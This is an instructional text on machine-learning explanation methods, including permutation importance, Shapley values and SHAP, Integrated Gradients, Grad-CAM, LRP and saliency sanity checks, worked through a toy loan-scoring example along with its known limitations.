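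importance of feature j = (1/n) × the sum of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − (1/n) × the sum of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The lender's model reproduces the four recorded scores exactly, so its original loss is zero. After a random shuffle, each applicant has an even chance of getting an income that is wrong by 20, which gives a squared error of 400. The average loss over all shuffles is therefore 200. A wrong debt or a wrong time in the job changes the score by only 10, so the average for each is 50. A single shuffle of the incomes could give a loss as low as 0 or as high as 400, so *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for measuring importance, advises repeating the shuffle.

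*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the loss after shuffling a feature by the original loss, instead of subtracting. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. If shuffling debt raised the lender's error rate on its 200 test borrowers from 22% to 33%, the ratio would be 1.5.

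Fisher and colleagues also warn that equally accurate models can rely on different features. Among the formulas that fit the lender's records, income has an importance of 200 in "income − debt", 50 in "half of income + 5" and zero in "debt + 10". They therefore recommend reporting the lowest and highest importance among all models of a chosen type that predict about equally well. For the lender's family of formulas, the range for income starts at zero and has no upper limit.

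Shuffling also creates unrealistic cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling would require predictions for pregnant men. The paper's simulation had 2,000 cases and ten features with known weights, and two of the features were strongly correlated (0.9). Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others with the same true weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear models kept the correct order, so the distortion comes from flexible models predicting poorly for combinations of values missing from their training data.

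One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that keeps the altered cases close to real ones. In a linear model of Boston house prices that included interactions between features, this version reduced the importance score of land zoned for large plots from about 220 to 0.72.

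Restricted shuffling, however, measures only the information that a feature adds to the others. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct value for each correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the formula stays the same. For the lender, income and debt would both get zero, because anyone who knows one can work out the other.

### Sensitivity

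Sensitivity is the slope of the model's output at a particular case:

sensitivity to feature j = ∂f/∂xⱼ

For a yes-or-no feature, the analyst subtracts the output for "no" from the output for "yes". The slope depends on the units. Recording income in single units instead of thousands would reduce the lender's slope from 1 to 0.001 without changing any decision. To make features comparable, Borgonovo and colleagues average the squared slope over the data, multiply by the feature's variance and divide by the output's variance. This gives 1 × 100 ÷ 50 = 2 for the lender's income and 1 × 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 for debt. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a related approach, the Sobol index, which splits the output's variance into parts for single features and for their interactions.

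A slope can also miss a threshold. If the output is the lender's decision instead of the score, its sensitivity to Ana's income is zero, because a slightly higher income would still lead to a refusal.

### Dividing one prediction fairly

Ana scored 15 points below the average. The Shapley value, which Data Shapley uses to share credit among training cases, can also divide this gap among her features. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for games with several players. Here the features are the players, and the value of a set of features S is the model's average output when the analyst knows only those features:

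v(S) = (1/n) × the sum over past cases i of f(Ana's values for the features in S, case i's values for the rest)

With no features known, the average score is 30. If the analyst gives all four past applicants Ana's debt of 25, their scores become 15, 35, 5 and 25, with an average of 20, so her debt accounts for −10. Adding her income leaves the average at 20, and adding her time in the job lowers it to 15. The contributions are:

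| Feature | Ana | Average | Weight in the formula | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Debt | 25 | 15 | −1 | −10 |
| Two years in job | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | −5 |
| Total | | | | 15 − 30 = −15 |

For a weighted sum like this one, each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, regardless of the order in which the analyst adds the features. The contributions change with the baseline, however. If the baseline is only the three approved applicants, whose average score is 33.3, Ana's contributions are −3.3 for income, −8.3 for debt and −6.7 for time in the job.

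Order matters when features interact, as they do in the lender's decision. Counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the values of the sets are:

| Ana's features known | Average decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Income | 0.75 |
| Debt | 0.5 |
| Time in job | 0.5 |
| Any two | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 |

Adding debt first lowers the average by 0.25. Adding it after time in the job changes nothing, and adding it last lowers the average by 0.5. The Shapley value is the mean over all possible orders. For M features, the formula is:

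φⱼ = the sum, over sets S without j, of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before j. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. For debt:

(1/3 × −0.25) + (1/6 × −0.25) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/3 × −0.5) = −0.29

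Time in the job also gets −0.29, and income gets −0.17, for a total of −0.75. Income contributed to Ana's refusal, but not to her score, because a higher income could have made up for the other two. Anyone giving an explanation should say whether it concerns the score or the decision.

### Why this rule and not another

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list the four classical axioms that Shapley values satisfy:

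- efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline
- symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same contribution
- dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero
- additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof breaks the game into simpler games, each with an amount that appears only when every member of a particular group is present. By efficiency, the shares in each simpler game must add up to that amount. By symmetry, the group's members must share it equally, and by the dummy axiom, everyone else gets nothing. Additivity then allows the analyst to add the shares from the simpler games to get each player's share in the original game.

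For Ana's refusal, the pieces are −0.25 for debt, −0.25 for time in the job, +0.25 for the two together and −0.5 for all three features. The +0.25 corrects for overlap, because either feature alone lowers the average to 0.5 and both together lower it no further. Debt's share is its own −0.25, half of the +0.25 and a third of the −0.5, which again adds up to −0.29.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the same rule from slightly different conditions. One condition, consistency, requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's contribution does not fall. They showed that LIME's usual settings can violate such conditions.

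The axioms determine how to divide the total, but not what v(S) should measure. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) divides a model's accuracy instead of a prediction. Its method, SAGE, considers every set of features, whereas permutation importance removes only one feature at a time. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) that when the scores mislead, the cause is the usual choice of v, not Shapley's rule.

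### How SHAP makes the calculation practical

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies Shapley values to individual predictions. As with Data Shapley, the exact calculation covers every possible set. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets of features, and it has to score many altered records for each one.

The simplest shortcut is again to sample random orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, takes a sample of sets and fits a weighted sum to their values, much as LIME does. It differs from LIME in how it weights the sets:

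weight of a set with s of the M features = (M − 1) ÷ [ (number of sets of size s) × s × (M − s) ]

With ten features, a set of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. Very small and very large sets show most clearly what a feature does alone, or what it adds when nearly all the others are known. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the contributions to add up exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights reproduce the Shapley values if the fit includes every set, but fitting to a sample of sets gives only an estimate.

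TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees and forests, needs no sampling. Reaching a final branch of a tree depends only on the features along the path to it, so the software can calculate what share of the sets of features would lead there without listing every set. It then adds the results for all the trees, as the additivity axiom allows. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this gives exact values in polynomial time, so the work doesn't double with every added feature.

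Researchers have continued to reduce the computation that the other versions need. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how many samples are enough, under certain conditions, for accurate estimates with n features. The number grows in proportion to n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for LeverageSHAP, which samples the sets differently, compared with 2ⁿ for the exact calculation. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses a tree-based model to correct sampled estimates. With enough samples, its error could be several orders of magnitude smaller than LeverageSHAP's, but this depended on how closely the trees approximated v. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) works on tree models and lets the analyst set a limit on the error before the calculation starts.

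The time needed to explain a prediction also depends heavily on the speed of the model being explained. In tests for *ExplainerPFN* (2026), SHAP took about 95 seconds to estimate 1,000 feature contributions for a random forest, but less than two seconds for a small neural network. ExplainerPFN, a network trained to estimate the contributions directly, took two to three seconds for either. With a slow model, this saves useful time for a lender with thousands of refusals to explain, as long as the lender checks a sample against a slower calculation.

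### What to assume about the missing features

Most models cannot score an application without a value for income, so the analyst has to fill in any inputs that a set leaves out. Ana's calculation used the interventional method, which takes the missing values from all past applicants, regardless of the known values. The conditional method, also called observational, takes them only from cases that match the known values.

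No past applicant had Ana's income or debt, so the conditional method would need a further model of how the features are related. P3, who had an income of 30, a debt of 10 and less than two years in the job, allows an exact comparison:

| P3's features known | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Income | 20 | 25 |
| Debt | 35 | 25 |
| Time in job | 25 | 25 |
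| Income and debt | 25 | 25 |
| Income and time in job | 15 | 20 |
| Debt and time in job | 30 | 20 |
| All three | 20 | 20 |

The interventional contributions are −10 for income, +5 for debt and −5 for time in the job. The conditional ones are −2.5, −2.5 and −5. Both sets add up to P3's 10 points below the average, but the contribution of debt changes sign. It is positive in the interventional set because P3 owed less than average, which raises the score in the lender's formula. It is negative in the conditional set because the past applicants who owed 10 also had low incomes, so a low debt is a sign of a low score.

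### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the interventional averages are the right definition. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever their relationship in the outside world. To find out what one input does, the analyst should therefore change it and leave the others alone.

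Their simplest example is a model that returns the first of two features and ignores the second. If the two always have the same value, the conditional method splits the credit equally between them, while the interventional method gives the ignored feature none. The dummy axiom allows the equal split because it applies to v, and knowing the second feature changes the conditional average. For P3, a reader could take a debt contribution of −2.5 to mean that borrowing more would help, although this would lower the score.

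The main objection to the interventional method is that, like partial dependence, it runs the model on cases that may not exist, which can produce absurd results. In the linear model of Boston house prices, Borgonovo and colleagues found that the property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448 for a house with a predicted value of 6, on a scale where the average was about 22.5. The calculation had used predictions as low as −1,000. The problem was much smaller for a random forest trained on the same data.

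The alternative formulas for the lender's records show what each method can detect:

| Formula, before the 10 for time in the job | P3, interventional: income, debt, time in job | P3, conditional: income, debt, time in job |
|---|---|---|
| income − debt | −10, +5, −5 | −2.5, −2.5, −5 |
| half of income + 5 | −5, 0, −5 | −2.5, −2.5, −5 |
| debt + 10 | 0, −5, −5 | −2.5, −2.5, −5 |

The interventional method distinguishes the three models, but the conditional method cannot because it uses only real records, for which the models agree. This is a weakness if P3 wants to know how the lender calculated the score, but it can be an advantage for someone studying applicants in general, who has no reason to prefer one of the formulas.

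Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defended both methods on these grounds and tested each on a task that suited it. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by contribution, and changed up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than the other method's. This was almost certain, because in a linear model the interventional contribution measures how much the output moves when a feature returns to its average. The result confirms that the method describes the model, but not that a real applicant could make those changes.

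For the second task, they used real measurements of gene activity to simulate a cancer drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional method divided the credit among the group and found more of the 40 genes. But the interventional method also found more when they trained a model that spread its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while estimating the quantities for the conditional method took six hours on a laptop.

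Giving credit to an unused feature can also help detect discrimination. A lender might leave ethnicity out of its model but include a postcode that largely reveals it. The conditional method could then give ethnicity a contribution. Chen and colleagues point out that an analyst could find such substitutes more simply by checking correlations directly.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice a "catch-22", because one method needs an extra model of the data and the other relies on unrealistic cases. Some researchers have looked for a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) limits the interventional approach to realistic data, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) suggests using knowledge of which features cause others. The two standard methods agree if the features are independent.

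*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the interventional version of TreeSHAP by default for tables, with a discussion of the conditional version when two columns are functionally related, as income and debt are in the lender's data. The interventional figures are the better answer for an applicant who asks how the model reached a score, but the lender should add that it cannot separate the effects of income and debt using its records.

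### How accurate are the scores?

Researchers can measure accuracy by building models for which they know the right answer. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each had one particular behaviour. The table shows the mean squared error of the scores from three methods, where zero is perfect:

| Behaviour of the model | KernelSHAP | Sampling of random orders | LIME |
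|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Some features cancel others | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Some features change the weight of others | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| All conditions must be true | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

All three methods worked for the weighted sum, so a test on a model like the lender's would not reveal their differences. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's larger errors to its use of a linear model to describe nonlinear behaviour. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear fit gives exact Shapley values when it includes every set. Sampling too few sets seems a more likely cause, especially since random-order sampling, which estimates the same values, did much better. However, random-order sampling was about ten times slower than the other methods in a separate test on text.

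Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained neural networks on artificial data instead of setting their weights by hand. Each dataset had 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise. The first number in each cell below is the rank correlation between the scores and the known answer, and the second is the share of credit that went to noise:

| Task | SHAP | LIME | AGOP-IxG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.64; 16% | 0.70; 17% | 0.71; 7% |
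| Curved relationships | 0.51; 41% | 0.36; 62% | 0.52; 24% |
| Interactions | 0.47; 50% | 0.23; 63% | 0.53; 40% |
| Time per dataset | 33 seconds | 15 seconds | 0.1 seconds or less |

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies each feature's difference from the average by a filtered slope. LIME did well on the weighted sum and poorly on everything else, as expected, because it fits a weighted sum.

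The test may be unfair to SHAP, which did badly on it. Katakam took the right answers from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained networks. The networks matched every training label, including those that random noise had changed, so they had probably learned to use some of the noise features. If so, a method that accurately explains the networks should give those features credit. For the two harder tasks, Katakam also calculated the right answers from slopes, which favours methods based on slopes.

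The advantage disappeared on real data. Katakam replaced each method's highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. For predictions of income and credit card default, no method did meaningfully better than the others. This test concerns rankings over a whole dataset, so it cannot show which method would best explain a single refusal.

How a developer prepares the data can also change the scores. Patel kept a classifier fixed and grouped people's ages into bands in six ways. In all six tests, KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than it usually varies between runs. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the explanation changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features was much steadier than the scores, as in the repeated runs of LIME.

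## Gradient methods and heat maps for images and text

Scores for pixels make sense only for one picture at a time, because the middle pixel may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, whereas income means the same thing for every applicant. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, or saliency map, in which brighter areas have higher scores.

Photographs also have far more inputs than a loan application. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a 100 by 100 pixel image, which has 10,000 inputs. For Shapley values, trying just one order of these inputs would take 10,000 runs of the network. LIME needs fewer runs because it scores patches instead of pixels, but it cannot show detail smaller than a patch.

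Neural networks allow an approach that uses gradients and takes less computation. A gradient is the list of a model's slopes, or sensitivities, one for each input. For the lending model, the slopes are 1, −1 and 10. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates slopes during training, works backwards from the output and finds all of them in one pass, even for 10,000 pixels. A language network first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the software has to combine the slopes for those numbers into one score per token. These calculations require access to the network's internals.

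### From slopes to contributions

The simplest heat map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, so it measures sensitivity, not contribution. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared heat maps for a network that played the video game Breakout. The gradient map was brightest around the ball rather than on it, because it marked where the ball would have changed the network's prediction most.

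A gradient can also be zero even when a feature contributed to the score. Suppose the lender added one point for each year at the same address, up to a maximum of 10. Someone who had lived there for 20 years would have 10 extra points, but the gradient would be zero because another year would add nothing.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the input's value. For Ana, this gives 40 × 1 = 40 for income, 25 × −1 = −25 for debt and 0 × 10 = 0 for time in the job, which add up to her score of 15. For the person with 20 years at one address, the method still gives time at the address a contribution of zero, because its slope is zero.

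Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients to fix this. The method starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real input, measuring the slopes along the way. For a model f, an input x and a baseline b, the formula is:

contribution of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

The integral is the average slope along the straight line from b to x. With a baseline of zero years at the address, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the contribution is 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is correct.

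The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This is because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of the slopes times the changes in the features, and these changes in output add up to the whole difference. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(b), and they recommend adding more steps if it is further off.

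Completeness holds only if the output has no sudden jumps. If the lender applied the method to its decision instead of its score, every slope on the path from the average applicant (approved) to Ana (refused) would be zero, except at the threshold, where the slope is undefined. The contributions would add up to 0 instead of −1.

The straight path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. The first number is smaller all the way along the path, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of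 the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer new sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that other paths keep completeness, though they may treat interchangeable features differently.

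### What the baseline does to Ana's explanation

The average past applicant scores 30, and an applicant with zero for everything scores 0. Each contribution is again the weight in the formula multiplied by Ana's distance from the baseline:

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Two years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0 | −10 | −5 | 15 − 30 = −15 |
| All zero | +40 | −25 | 0 | 15 − 0 = 15 |

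Both rows are correct. The first explains why Ana scored lower than a typical applicant, and it matches her Shapley values. The second explains how her score builds up from nothing. The second row could lead her to think that her time in the job didn't affect her refusal, although two years in the job would have got her the loan.

The zero in the second row depends on how the lender records time in the job. Suppose the lender started every applicant at 10 points, recorded "less than two years" as 1, and subtracted 10 points for a 1. Every applicant's score would stay the same, but the all-zero baseline would now describe someone with long service and a score of 10, and Ana's contributions would be +40, −25 and −10. With the average applicant as baseline, time in the job would still contribute −5.

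In images too, inputs close to zero never appear on the map when the baseline is zero, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out. If a network recognises a black dog by its coat, a black baseline will leave the coat blank. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or random noise. For text, they use all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any real word. For a refused applicant, a typical or successful applicant is usually a more useful baseline than one with no income.

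### Class activation mapping and relevance propagation

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a method for convolutional networks, which detect small visual patterns across an image. The last convolutional layer produces grids called feature maps, each showing where one pattern occurs. CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight for a particular class, such as "wolf", and adds the results.

The original version works only if the network averages each feature map and feeds the averages directly into its final weighted sum. Grad-CAM removes this restriction by calculating the weights from gradients:

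- weight of feature map k = the average, over all positions, of the slope of the class score with respect to map k
- heat map = the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose one feature map has a value of 3 where there is fur, another has a value of 5 where there is snow, and their weights for "wolf" are 0.2 and 0.8. The heat map shows 0.6 on the fur and 4 on the snow, so a developer could see that the background mattered more. Grad-CAM maps are blurry because the last layer may have only a 7 by 7 grid of positions, and the software enlarges this grid to cover the photograph.

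Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the output and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. The basic rule is:

Rᵢ = the sum, over units j in the layer above, of (zᵢⱼ ÷ the sum of all contributions to j) × Rⱼ

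R is a unit's relevance, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 12 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 9 and 3. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. For the lending formula, the rule gives Ana scores of 40, −25 and 0, the same as gradient times input.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input, because the scores depend on how each network arranges its calculation. A developer studying one particular network might accept this, but it is harder to justify to an applicant, who would get the same result from either network.

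### A copyright tag that looked like a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two image classifiers, a neural network and an older Fisher vector model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, an established benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two were about equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which rewards ranking pictures with horses above the others, was 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

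The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these pictures, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag did not change the neural network's classification.

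Checking heat maps one by one takes a lot of work, so the team also wrote software that groups similar maps. It found four strategies in the older model's horse predictions, two of which relied on the tag. It also revealed that the neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue border that the developers' software had added to make the pictures square, a fault people had missed when looking at individual maps.

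The same approach has exposed faults in medical models. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another source. Heat maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the positive and negative images. Swapping these markers between images changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the evidence that the networks used the markers does not depend on heat maps alone.

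### Heat maps that survive a scrambled network

A heat map can look convincing simply because it outlines the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the model at all, produces pictures much like some heat maps. They proposed two tests:

1. Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing down to the first layer. Compare the heat maps before and after.
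2. Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its heat maps with those of a normally trained network.

If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. The researchers applied these tests to networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the first test also to a large photograph classifier. Scrambling the weights had these effects:

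| Method | Effect on the heat map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Clear change |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Positive and negative scores became mixed up, but the outline of the object remained |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

Guided backpropagation calculates gradients but discards negative values at each step of the backward pass, which makes the heat map sharper. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heat map by a Grad-CAM map. Gradient times input multiplies the gradients by the input image, so the image's outline stays visible even when the gradients are random.

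Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods may fail the tests because of the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. They put two photographs side by side, such as a baboon and an espresso, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that an explanation should depend on the model, but they were concerned that the tests may be too weak to show which method is better.

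*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises a more serious objection to ranking methods by these tests. A map of random noise gets an excellent score because it is different every time. Scrambling only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers ignore the grass in a photograph, a faithful map should ignore it both before and after the scrambling. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, nearly the reverse of the ranking from the scrambling test.

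The result also depends on how the analyst measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after scrambling, which suggests failure, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that LIME and KernelSHAP maps kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 on two fully scrambled networks, although the ranking of the pixels changed a lot. The shapes remained because the software bases the patches on the photograph.

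### How researchers check heat maps now

Researchers still use the scrambling test as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one of several diagnostics while acknowledging the objections by Binder and colleagues.

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. In a deletion test, the analyst removes the pixels with the highest scores first, and the prediction should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores those pixels first, so the prediction should rise quickly. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a prediction may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything the network saw in training.

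Remove-and-retrain deals with this problem. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes how the analyst removes the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the pixels were important, the new classifier should be much less accurate. The test takes far more computation, and it measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for a new network, which may not be the information the original network used.

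A developer who suspects a specific shortcut can test for it most directly by editing the image, as the researchers did with the copyright tag and the X-ray markers. This test does not require the whole heat map to be accurate.

### Which parts of a prompt shaped an answer?

The same question applies to words in language models. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can depend on the prompt and everything written so far. Grad-ELLM, a method from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), uses gradients and attention weights to calculate scores for each new token, then combines them over the whole answer. Attention weights control how much the model draws on each earlier token.

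A prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 200 would produce two million scores, too many for anyone to read, so an analyst can score whole sentences or documents instead. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines this as giving one score to each unit of context, such as a retrieved document or an earlier message. Removing each of 50 documents in turn takes 50 extra runs of the model, compared with 10,000 for individual tokens. Removal also works when a model's internals are secret and gradients can't be used. But, as with deleting training records one at a time, if two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may not change the answer.

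Researchers mostly judge faithfulness by removing text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies two tests to open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Blanking out the highest-scoring tokens should make the original answer much less likely, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. For models that can be accessed only through their text output, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) generates a new answer from the altered prompt and uses another model to judge whether the new answer still implies the original sentence.

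*ICE* (2026) compared gradients and attention in seven models and six languages and found that neither was always better. For the model LFM2 in French, gradients had a faithfulness score of 73.4% and attention 59.6%. For a Qwen model in German, attention was slightly ahead, at 82.7% to 80.4%. For some prompts the scores were misleading, and the model's confidence did not indicate when this happened. The choice of method mattered less for long texts, with differences below 2.1% for full film reviews and 11.8% for short extracts. A developer therefore can't assume that a method validated on one model or language will work on another.

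The study that introduced Grad-ELLM points out that a method's faithfulness score can improve simply because the test leaves more of the prompt in place. If one method's test keeps 80% of a prompt and another's keeps 20%, the model's answer in the first test will probably stay closer to the original, even if the first method's importance scores are worse. A fair comparison has to keep the same amount of text for both methods.

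Language models can also answer using facts learned in training. Suppose a prompt includes a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, and the user asks for the capital. Removing the document will hardly affect the answer, so an influence score near zero is correct, even though the document fully supports the answer. Influence scores can therefore help someone investigating whether a document affected the model's answer, but they can miss documents that someone checking the answer needs.

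## What feature-influence scores cannot show

According to *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024), a Shapley value measures how far a feature's value moved a prediction away from the average. It does not show what would happen if the feature changed, although people often use it for that. For example, Ana's income could contribute 0 to her score even though each extra thousand she earned would add a point.

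*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team studying cancer trials took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

Even the sign of a contribution can be misleading about whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses a model that subtracts the square of a feature, so someone with a value of 4 loses 16 points. If other people's values range evenly from 2 to 5, the average loss is 13 and this person's contribution is −3. If they range evenly from 2 to 8, the average loss is 28 and the contribution is +12. In both cases, slightly increasing this person's value would lower their output at a rate of 8 points per unit.

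### Same contribution, opposite effects

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem affects every method with two properties:

- completeness: the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline
- linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's contribution depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.

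SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. For a model that is a sum of separate functions, the two properties leave only one possible answer:

contribution of feature j = fⱼ(Ana's value) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline values

The formula uses the function only at Ana's value and the baseline values, not between them. The table shows three models that differ only in how many points they give for income. In each model, the points change linearly between the listed incomes. The baseline is the four past applicants, who earn 30 or 50.

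| Model | Points at 30 | At 35 | At 40 (Ana) | At 45 | At 50 | Contribution of Ana's income | Effect of earning 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 − 40 = 0 | +5 |
| Model with a dip | 30 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 50 | 40 − 40 = 0 | −5 |
| Model with a steep end | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 70 | 40 − 50 = −10 | +5 |

The lender's model and the model with a dip produce the same scores for Ana and all four past applicants, and her income has the same contribution in both. But earning 5 more would help her under the lender's model and hurt her under the model with a dip. The model with a steep end matches the lender's model exactly for incomes near Ana's, yet her income has a different contribution, −10.

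The general proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the case in question, and some of its baseline values must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

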